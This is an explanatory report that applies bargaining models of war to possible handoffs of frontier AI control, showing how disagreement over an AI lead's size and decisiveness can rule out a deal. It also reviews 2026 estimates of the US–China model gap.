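# Disagreement over how decisive an AI lead is, and why it can prevent a handoff of control

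## What is a handoff of AI control, and when could both sides gain from one?

In a handoff of AI control, the company, state or group of states that controls frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, transfers that control to another actor or to a joint body. The idea comes up because companies and governments are competing to build more capable systems, and some of the people involved think the competition leaves too little time for safety work. If the leader agreed to share control, the others would have less reason to hurry.

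The leader is the actor with the most capable AI. The laggard is a rival or coalition with less capable AI that wants a share of control. The transfer deal sets out what the leader gives up and what it gets in return, which might be money, votes in a joint body or the laggard's promise to stop its own AI programme.

Whether either side wants such a deal depends on what it expects to happen without one. That expectation depends on how far ahead it thinks the leader is and how much it thinks the lead matters, and the two sides may disagree widely about both. Great powers have not yet negotiated a handoff of frontier AI, so arguments about how a negotiation would go rely on bargaining theory, analogies with earlier arms negotiations and measurements of the current gap.

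### Two examples on paper

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

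Here the party that has fallen behind yields control to the leader, whereas in most proposals the leader shares control with those behind it. OpenAI also asked for no share in return, since it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to reach the goal. The clause takes effect only if somebody judges that another project is ahead and likely enough to finish within two years, and OpenAI did not specify who makes that judgment. Suppose that OpenAI's staff put the rival's chance at 40 percent and the rival's staff put it at 60. OpenAI would carry on because its own estimate does not meet the condition, even though the rival's does.

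It is hard to say how far the promise still stands, but OpenAI has most likely kept the clause while no longer building its policy around it. The charter, including the clause, was on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside for another project in the new principles the company had published in April, and OpenAI's public policy agenda of June (OpenAI, 2026) said its work was guided by five principles, not by the charter. That spring, OpenAI and Microsoft also dropped a separate provision tied to AGI, under which OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would have ended once it reached AGI. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the payments now run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. When OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally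 thought AGI had arrived. The same newsletter, writing after the launch, found the charter's definition of AGI still in place.

Remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggest the same. In October 2026 he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was itself a handoff, in which the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through an international consortium that would supply models to the participating nations. Altman reportedly preferred an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. A company that sees its position this way seems unlikely to concede the race just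 because a rival is estimated to have a better-than-even chance of winning.

The other example is a draft agreement between states, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also track AI chips, keep any large concentration of them in monitored facilities and restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer. An executive council, with the United States and China as its initial members,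 would govern the coalition.

American laboratories could keep their models to themselves, but a joint body would gain the authority to decide whether frontier AI advances, which makes this a partial handoff. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI," which they put at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. In return, the United States would get a Chinese halt that it could verify, and both countries would avoid a risk of human extinction that Scher and colleagues regard as unacceptable.

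They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. Companies have also made little progress toward one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held talks in September 2026, but these appeared to be about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

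### Why some deal should suit both sides

The standard tool for thinking about such bargains comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, started from the puzzle that two sides sometimes fight even though both know beforehand that fighting will destroy things they value. They could instead agree in advance to whatever division the war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Pointing out that each side hoped to gain by fighting therefore explains little, because it leaves open why they did not find a settlement that both preferred.

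Racing for advanced AI has the same structure, at least to a first approximation. Let the whole stake, control over whatever advanced AI makes possible, equal 1. If the race runs its course, the leader prevails with probability p and takes everything; otherwise the laggard does. The race costs the leader c1 and the laggard c2, in the same units as the stake. Each party's outside option, which is what it expects to get if no deal comes about, is then:

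- for the leader, p − c1
- for the laggard, 1 − p − c2

Now let x be the leader's share under a deal, so that the laggard keeps 1 − x. The leader gains from the deal if x is greater than p − c1. The laggard gains if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c2, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c2. Both gain whenever

p − c1 < x < p + c2

and this interval is the bargaining range, the set of deals that both parties prefer to their outside options.

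If p = 0.7 and each side loses 0.1 by racing, the leader expects 0.6 from a race and the laggard expects 0.2. These add up to 0.8 because the race uses up 0.2. Any share for the leader between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than racing. At x = 0.7, for instance, the leader gets 0.7 instead of 0.6 and the laggard gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

The width of the range is c1 + c2, which does not depend on p. If the leader's chance rises to 0.9, the range shifts to between 0.8 and 1, but its width stays the same. A large lead therefore does not by itself prevent an agreement, because the leader asks for more and a laggard that sees the same odds has reason to concede it.

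Some of the assumptions behind Fearon's result fit AI less well than they fit territory. He assumes that the stake can be divided, whereas authority over a training run seems to be something one either has or lacks. Fearon doubts that indivisibility is often the real obstacle, because parties can add side payments, link issues or even draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. A leader that gave a joint body full authority over its training runs could still take its 0.7 in revenue, voting weight and guaranteed access. He also assumes that neither party likes gambling for its own sake. An actor that values total control far above a 70 percent share would break this assumption, and the bargaining range could then vanish.

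The assumption that both sides bear costs is more doubtful. War is plainly costly, but a company in an AI race earns money along the way and may see competition as a good thing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. If racing brought the leader a net benefit of 0.05, so that c1 were −0.05, the range in the example would narrow to between 0.75 and 0.8. A range exists only if the two costs add up to more than zero. Fearon's cost terms are also relative to the value of winning, so a bigger prize makes the same expense count for less and narrows the range further.

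The danger of racing widens the range of deals that both sides would accept. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Suppose that racing carries that risk, that a deal would remove it, and that there are no other costs. The leader then expects 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 from racing and the laggard expects 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so both gain from a deal that gives the leader between 0.63 and 0.73. This calculation treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. There is more room for a deal if the sides think extinction is much worse, but the danger creates no room if they think the risk is negligible.

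### Why the parties may still miss it

If a range exists, what keeps the parties out of it? Fearon finds two answers convincing, and both carry over to AI.

One is private information, which is what a party knows about its own strength and the other does not. A company knows how its unreleased models perform and how much of its research they now carry out, while outsiders mostly have to guess. Honest talk could close this gap, but each side bargains better by misstating what it knows. In the example above, a leader that convinces the laggard that p is 0.8 can push it to concede up to 0.9, and a laggard gains if the leader overrates the laggard's hidden programme. Both know this, so they discount what they hear and respond only to credible disclosure, meaning evidence that the other side has reason to believe. Even companies in the same country lack information about each other. NDTV Profit's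 *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. The result can be mutual optimism, where the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one. Mutual optimism shrinks the bargaining range, and removes it once the excess over one is greater than the joint costs of racing.

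The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself. This can happen even when both sides agree on every number. Imagine that the leader hands its systems to a joint body that the laggard dominates, in return for a promised share of 0.7. Without those systems, the leader might have only a 0.3 probability of winning a renewed race. If racing also meant losses of 0.1, the leader would accept any share above 0.2, so the laggard could cut the promised 0.7 almost to 0.2 before the leader had reason to walk out. A leader that foresees this will keep its systems. The same problem arises when a leader offers to share later, after its advantage has grown so large that it no longer needs the laggard's consent. Fearon traces preventive war to this inability to make binding promises, and not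 to the shift in power alone.

### What "decisive" covers

The leader's chance p depends on the lead, but people often misunderstand one another when they discuss that lead. Two officials who argue over whether it is decisive may disagree about how large it is now, how it will change or what the leader can achieve with it.

The gap is how far ahead the leader is now, in months or in measured capability. Scher and colleagues estimate it at six months. A laggard might accept that estimate, or might believe that its own unpublished work has already halved the gap.

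A lead compounds when better AI speeds up the leader's own research, which widens the gap. If both sides advance at the same pace, a six-month lead remains six months. But the lead grows if the leader's systems take over more and more of its research while the laggard's cannot yet do the same. Scher and colleagues think automated research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If that took a year, a six-month lead would equal half the time needed.

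Conversion is the step from having better AI to controlling outcomes, and the first does not guarantee the second. A company could have far better models than anyone else and still be unable to stop a foreign state from building its own data centres. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one side to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and keep it in place.

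Altman reportedly described three proposals to his staff, and the one he rejected as "terrible" involves both compounding and conversion. According to The News International, in this proposal one company's systems start to improve themselves, the company becomes far richer than any competitor, and it uses that wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", depriving its rivals of the processors on which AI runs. Someone can believe in the self-improvement and doubt the rest. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk, traces the image to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in 2022 to illustrate how much power such an act would need and explained that he was not advocating it. Finding and destroying the world's processors would take extraordinary capabilities, which a developer does not have merely because it is ahead.

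Compounding and conversion together determine decisiveness (m), which is how strongly a given gap raises the leader's chance of prevailing (p). Two people can agree on the size of the gap and still differ widely on p because they differ on m. One who expects the six-month gap neither to grow nor to give the leader much beyond better software might put p at 0.55. Another, who expects it to stretch into years and end in control over the rival's chip supply, might put p at 0.95. These figures are illustrative, but two such people would disagree about whether the American concession in the draft agreement gives up a slight edge or a nearly certain victory.

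## How much disagreement about the lead does it take to rule out every deal?

Two people can look at the same six-month lead and put the leader's chance of prevailing at 0.55 and 0.95. This disagreement endangers a deal when the leader holds the higher estimate and the laggard the lower one. If the leader instead believes the lower figure and the laggard fears the higher one, both expect little from the race and have more reason to settle.

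Let a be the chance of winning that the leader gives itself, and b the chance that the laggard gives itself. If the two agree about the odds, a and b add up to 1. If they disagree, the sum can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. As before, racing costs the leader c1 and the laggard c2, as fractions of the stake. The leader turns down any share below a − c1, and the laggard turns down any deal that leaves it with less than b − c2. There is only one stake to divide, so a deal that suits both exists only if the two minimum demands fit inside it:

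(a − c1) + (b − c2) ≤ 1

Moving the costs to the right-hand side gives

a + b − 1 ≤ c1 + c2

The left side is the excess created by mutual optimism, and the right side is the joint cost of racing.

In the earlier example, the leader had a 0.7 chance of winning, each side lost 0.1 by racing, and both sides would accept a deal that gave the leader a share between 0.6 and 0.8. If the laggard puts its own chance at 0.45 instead of 0.3, the leader still wants at least 0.6 but the laggard now wants at least 0.35, so the leader's share must fall between 0.6 and 0.65. If the laggard puts its chance at 0.6, it wants at least 0.5. The two demands then add up to 1.1, so no deal can satisfy both sides.

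The condition depends on the sum of the two sides' estimates of their own chances, not on the true odds. A leader that correctly puts its chance at 0.9 still can't reach a deal if the laggard wrongly puts its own at 0.5. With the same costs, even a leader that puts its chance at 0.95 can reach a deal if the laggard is pessimistic enough to put its own at 0.2.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee an agreement either. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the trade-off a state faces when it makes an offer but is unsure how strong the other side is. The other side is more likely to accept a generous offer, but a generous offer leaves less for the state making it. The best compromise usually carries some risk of refusal, so the parties can fail to agree even when some deals would be acceptable to both.

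### From months of lead to odds of winning

To see how quickly an ordinary disagreement reaches this limit, one needs a rule that turns a lead into a chance of winning. Economists who study innovation races and political scientists who study wars use contest success functions for this. These are formulas that give each competitor's chance from what each brings to the contest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, chose a logistic version for two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. If k1 and k2 are the two states' performance levels, the first state wins with probability e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)). Writing g for the gap k1 − k2, this simplifies to

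p = 1/(1 + e^(−mg))

where m is decisiveness. The leader's odds, p/(1 − p), are then e^(mg), so every further unit of gap multiplies the odds by the same factor. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss however large the gap. As m grows without limit, the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate a low m with research that has to search through many ideas, where a weaker team can get lucky, and a high m with technology that improves on something already in existence.

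Applying the formula to a dispute about AI takes it beyond its original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure performance on an abstract scale and give both states the same m. Below, g is in months and each side has its own m. Decisiveness also has a broader meaning here than in their model, covering how a lead compounds and how it converts into control, as well as luck in research.

They define performance as capability minus the effort a state spends on safety, since safety work slows a state down. The two sides can therefore also disagree about the lead because of their safety plans. A laggard that secretly plans to skip most of its safety work will see a smaller gap than a leader that compares only each side's models and chips.

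Suppose the leader believes it is 9 months ahead and that m is 0.3, so each month of lead multiplies its odds by about 1.35. It then puts its own chance at 1/(1 + e^(−2.7)), or 0.94. The laggard believes the gap is 3 months and m is 0.1, so it puts the leader's chance at 0.57 and its own at 0.43. The table shows this case and some variations. All the figures are illustrative, not estimates of the present race.

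| Beliefs about the gap and about m | Leader's own chance (a) | Laggard's own chance (b) | Excess (a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: 9 months, m = 0.3; laggard: 3 months, m = 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.426 | 0.36 |
| Both: 6 months; leader: m = 0.3, laggard: m = 0.1 | 0.858 | 0.354 | 0.21 |
| Both: m = 0.2; leader: 9 months, laggard: 3 months | 0.858 | 0.354 | 0.21 |
| Leader: 9 months, m = 0.1; laggard: 3 months, m = 0.3 | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0 |
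| Both: no gap; any values of m | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

In the first case, a deal would be possible only if racing would make the two sides lose more than a third of everything at stake. If inspectors then convinced both sides that the gap was 6 months, the excess would drop only to 0.21, because the sides would still disagree about how decisive a 6-month lead is. The excess would also drop to 0.21 if they agreed that m was 0.2 but still disagreed about the gap.

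In the fourth row, the leader thinks its lead is long but not very decisive, and the laggard thinks it is short but very decisive. They still agree on the odds, because the product mg is 0.9 for both, which puts the leader's chance at 0.71. Disagreement about the lead makes a deal harder to reach only when the leader's value for mg is higher than the laggard's.

The dispute over m has no effect on the odds when the gap is zero, because neither side has a lead. It also matters little at very long leads, which even the sceptic considers close to decisive. If the leader puts m at 0.3 and the laggard puts it at 0.1, the excess is 0.05 at an agreed gap of one month, peaks at about 0.23 between eight and nine months, and falls to 0.08 at two years. Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead at six months, which would be close to that peak, although other values of m would move the peak.

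Could two well-informed governments really differ by a factor of three on m? Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state's belief about m tends to depend on how quickly and how surely it expects research to advance. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 that a bomb would need, ranged from one pound to 44 tons. At that stage it was unclear how much extra effort would improve anyone's chances. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long its bombs would take. If two rival programmes had reached that point a year apart, they would have differed sharply about m during that year, even if they had agreed on who was ahead.

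### A danger that both sides share

The higher the joint cost of racing, the more disagreement a deal can survive. Studies of war have found the same. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fey and Ramsay showed in 2011 that a perfectly peaceful outcome is possible only when the joint cost of war is large enough.

With AI, much of that cost may be the shared risk of disaster, which the earlier example put at 10 percent. Powell writes the cost of war as a fraction d of the territory that the fighting destroys, and d can stand for this risk too. If a deal would remove the risk and racing has no other cost, the leader wants at least (1 − d)a and the laggard at least (1 − d)b, and a deal exists if

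(1 − d)(a + b) ≤ 1

If d is 10 percent, a deal is possible only when a and b add up to no more than 1.11. Mildly optimistic parties could still reach a deal, but the parties in the first row of the table could not, because their sum is 1.36 and they would need a d of about 27 percent. If they agreed on a 6-month gap, a d of about 18 percent would be enough.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger, in which case each applies its own d to its own chance. In the first row, a deal becomes possible if the leader puts the risk at 40 percent and the laggard puts it at 2 percent, but not if those estimates are swapped. The leader's estimate matters more because it reduces the larger of the two demands. A laggard's warnings about catastrophe therefore do little to make a deal possible while the leader feels safe.

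Each side's view of how bad the other's victory would be also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this enmity. They assign a value of 1 to a state's own victory, 0 to a disaster, and something in between to a rival's safe victory, with a lower value when enmity is greater. They remark that the United States would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany.

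The condition above can include the same idea if each side values a shared outcome in proportion to the shares. Suppose each side considers the rival's safe victory half as good as its own. A disaster is as bad as before, but who wins matters less, so a 10 percent risk of disaster is enough for a deal as long as a and b add up to no more than 1.33, compared with 1.11 under total enmity.

### Parties that would rather not gamble

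So far, a party has valued a 70 percent chance of getting everything exactly as much as a guaranteed 70 percent share. Most people would prefer the guarantee when the stake is large, which is why they insure their houses. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this preference to great powers in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Its example is the United States and China before either has pulled away. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other falls back to 1 unit.

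Forethought assumes that both countries value resources logarithmically, so a tenfold increase is worth the same to a country whether it starts from 1 unit or from 1,000. If the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, then in base-10 logarithms winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so a chance p of winning is worth 4p. A guaranteed 10^(4p) units would be worth the same, and economists call this amount the gamble's certainty equivalent. At even odds it is only 100 units, while an equal split would give each country 5,000.

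This leaves a lot of room for agreement. When both countries accept the same odds, both prefer an even split to racing unless one has more than about a 92.5 percent chance of winning. Above that, they can still reach a deal, but it has to favor the leader. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the leader demands about 91 percent of the resources. Forethought uses "surplus" to mean the resources left after both countries' minimum demands are met. The surplus is 98 percent of all resources at even odds, 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 9 percent when it has a 99 percent chance.

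In Forethought's scenario the two countries are uncertain but agree on the odds. If each instead uses its own estimate, the certainty equivalents still have to fit into the total, and a deal exists if

10^(4a) + 10^(4b) ≤ 10,000

Equally optimistic parties therefore fail to find a deal only if each puts its own chance above about 92.5 percent. Their estimates, a and b, could add up to as much as 1.85 and still allow a deal. If the parties cared only about expected shares and lost nothing by racing, a deal would require a sum of no more than 1. In the first row of the table, the leader would want at least about 5,600 units and the laggard at least about 50, so any share for the leader between 56 and 99.5 percent would suit both.

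In that example, one cautious party is enough to make a deal possible. If the leader cared only about its expected share, it would want about 9,370 units, which leaves more than the 50 that a cautious laggard would accept. If instead the leader were cautious and the laggard cared only about its expected share, the leader would want 5,600 units and the laggard about 4,260, which together are just within the total available.

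These results depend on how complete a defeat is. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, two equally optimistic parties would fail to reach a deal once each put its own chance of winning at about 85 percent. A country that expects to keep its territory, its nuclear weapons and a respectable AI industry after losing the race has less need for a deal as insurance.

They depend even more on the assumption that states value power logarithmically, which Forethought states but does not argue for. On this scale, 5,000 units are worth 3.7 and 10,000 are worth 4, so a government would have to consider an equal split with its main rival more than nine-tenths as good as having everything. That is plausible if the government wants resources to make its citizens rich, because half of an enormous total would be more than any country could use for a long time. It is much less plausible if the government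 wants power over its rival or protection from it, because the rival would have the other half.

The assumption fits the laggard's position better, because losing could mean subjection and even a small guaranteed share might prevent that. A confident leader has less to fear, but as the example shows, the laggard's caution can be enough to make a deal possible.

Powell maintains that destructive fighting leaves room for a bargain even when a party likes to gamble, as some founders of technology companies might. Instead of racing, the parties could draw lots for the whole stake, with the leader's chance set between (1 − d)a and 1 − (1 − d)b. This offers the gambler the same thrill as the race without the disaster. Such a chance exists whenever (1 − d)(a + b) is at most 1, which is the earlier condition. A taste for risk therefore need not make a deal harder to reach than that condition implies,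 and an aversion to risk makes one easier. But the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result.

### When the size of the gap itself decides

All of these calculations let the terms adjust to the leader's strength, but real deals may be less flexible. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a deal in which the leader gives the laggard technology and the laggard stops competing. The deal is modelled on the nuclear bargain in which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

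In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can spend resources on research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. It takes an unknown number of discoveries to reach transformative AI. In every later period, the state that got there first benefits and the other suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. The leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks these terms, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gains knowledge without doing its own research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The leader keeps control of the most advanced system, so this falls short of a handoff, but it raises the same question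 of when each side prefers a bargain to the race.

Stafford and Trager calculated the answer for one set of values, in which research succeeds in 40 percent of periods, each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the transformative one, and the loser's loss per period is four times the winner's gain. When the leader is only one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. When the leader is three or more ahead, it expects to win anyway and keeps its discoveries to itself. Both cooperate only at a gap of two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

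A large lead can thus prevent a deal even when nobody disputes it. In the simple bargaining formula, a stronger leader would ask for a bigger share and get it. Here, the leader has to give one discovery for each one it makes, and if that is more than it is willing to give, it cannot offer less.

The effect does not appear everywhere. If ordinary AI discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race even if it is offered nothing in return. If they bring very large benefits, the two sides race whatever the gap. Stafford and Trager also found that lower stakes can remove the deal. When they made losing a quarter as bad, the laggard was willing to give up at any gap, but the leader was no longer worried enough to share at any gap. For some other values, a deal is possible at more than one gap size. The figure of two therefore illustrates the mechanism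 but cannot be converted directly into months.

Stafford and Trager's main model assumes both states know the gap between them. Suppose instead that each acts on its own estimate and expects the other to keep its side of the deal. With the same thresholds, the leader cooperates if it believes the gap is two discoveries or less, and the laggard cooperates if it believes the gap is two or more. If the true gap is two, an error of one discovery can prevent the deal. The laggard might think a secret advance has brought it within one discovery of the leader, or the leader might overlook one of the laggard's discoveries and think it is three ahead.

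Errors in the other direction preserve a deal. If the leader is four discoveries ahead but suspects a hidden programme and thinks the gap is two, it keeps sharing, though it would stop if it knew the true gap. A laggard that is one discovery behind but believes it is three behind stays out of a race it would otherwise enter. New information can therefore end a deal as well as save one. The two sides' estimates can also be far apart, since a leader that thinks the gap is one and a laggard that thinks it is five would both cooperate.

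This is a simplification, because each side would also think about what the other believes. A leader that knows its rival is overconfident would expect the rival to break the terms, and so might not offer them.

Stafford and Trager worked out two cases in which one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one, the laggard cannot observe the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. Since discoveries come at random, the gap between them drifts. If the leader has a run of bad luck, the gap may close, and the leader then has nothing to give that the laggard lacks when the next transfer is due. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, and the deal collapses.

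In the other case, where the laggard can do research in secret, a deal can survive if transformative AI is likely to take many periods or if accidents are frequent or costly, because the laggard then gains too little from cheating. Both kinds of deal hold for some parameter values and fail for others, so a deal does not require perfect monitoring. But Stafford and Trager only examined states that know the gap between them at the start, not states that disagree about it.

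### Can the prize be divided?

Every condition above assumes that the parties have something to divide. Emery-Xu and colleagues reject this assumption for technology races, arguing that the winner may gain so much power so suddenly that it makes little sense to think in terms of "bargaining over shares of a pie". They cite Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If they are right, the negotiation these conditions describe could not take place, however closely the parties agreed about the lead.

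Part of the answer is that even when a race is winner-takes-all, the alternatives to racing need not be. The race in Forethought's model has an extreme winner and an extreme loser, but the deal divides resources rather than the victory. Stafford and Trager leave the leader in sole control of transformative AI and compensate the laggard with other knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves see room for agreements that share technology or pay a weak laggard to stay out of the race. Their objection applies most strongly to authority over frontier systems.

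If the whole prize must go to one side, the parties could draw lots for it, as described above. The limit on mutual optimism is the same as for a divisible prize, because a leader that puts its chance of winning at 0.94 will not accept a draw that gives it a 0.6 chance, just as it will not accept a 0.6 share.

Unlike a division, a draw gives the loser a reason to break the deal. In the earlier example, a leader that lost the draw would get nothing under the deal but could still expect 0.6 from racing. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because a bargain that both sides prefer exists, but it is hard to make them keep it. Taking turns, which Fearon also suggests, would have the same weakness in an AI race, because whoever went first might use their turn to prevent the other side from getting one.

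Fearon adds that when states cannot divide an issue in practice, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself. For example, a legislature might refuse to place national laboratories under foreign inspectors, even though an inspectorate with defined powers is possible. Such an obstacle can disappear when the government changes.

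## How large is the lead in AI, and who can tell?

In the worked examples, the leader believed it was 9 months ahead, while the laggard believed the gap was 3 months. Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 cover nearly the same range. Almost all of them come from testing released models and finding how long ago an American model did equally well, so they leave out anything either side has built but not released.

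### Estimates in months

Most estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often use the open–closed gap to measure the gap between the countries. This measure is imperfect, since Alibaba keeps some models closed and several American companies publish weights. In May 2026 this made little difference, because Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 scored above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus in data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

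Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure comes from an index that combines many test results. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers only cyber tasks, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more fields and tends to find a longer lag. In May, CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which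 OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Estimates in political debate are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from late 2026, puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China".

Observers also disagree about whether the lead is shrinking or growing. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that top Chinese models were 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a public test, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the lag, then between three and six months, could grow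 to nine. Its reasons were that Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and that American companies had made their models harder to copy.

A week before that, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August. The finding matches one in a study from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the lag would be about four months if the two models were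 equally capable. Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 and got its figure of 6 to 7 months. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 has the same kinds of abilities as Mythos Preview but is weaker overall.

American laboratories are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points, ahead of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156.2) and Meta's Muse Spark (155.1). Opus 4.7 and Muse Spark each came out about two months after the first model from any company to score at least as high. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, running from 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 151.5 to 163.7 for Muse Spark. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index that Tom's Hardware cites. Under a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter, the companies might struggle to agree on which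 of them was ahead.

### One model, several lags

Testers have reached quite different conclusions about the same Chinese models. The table gives the lag for two of these models, counted from the release of the American model each one matched.

| Basis of the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | about 2 months | at most 2 months |
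| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | no figure | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | about 8 months | about 6 months |

To get from test scores to months, CAISI borrows a method from the design of school examinations. Each model i has a capability θi, each task j has a difficulty δj, and the model solves the task with probability

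p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θi − δj)))

CAISI fits these values to the results and rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI then looked for an earlier American model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, which was eight months old.

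This formula gives each model a single level of capability, although models can be strong in one field and weak in another. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A defence ministry might care mostly about cyber, and weighting the fields that way would have cut GLM-5.2's lag in CAISI's July report from six months to four. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag on cyber than overall, though they come from different months and models.

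Easy tests hide the lead, so someone could accurately quote the same report to make it look small or large. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 percent of problems in the style of a well-known mathematics competition, and Mythos Preview solved 99.5 percent. Both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate the models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

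Private tests also matter because public ones can understate the gap. CAISI attributes the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and its own figure of eight to the choice of tests. It confirmed DeepSeek's score on one public science test, but found the model weaker on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern, with public tests understating the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

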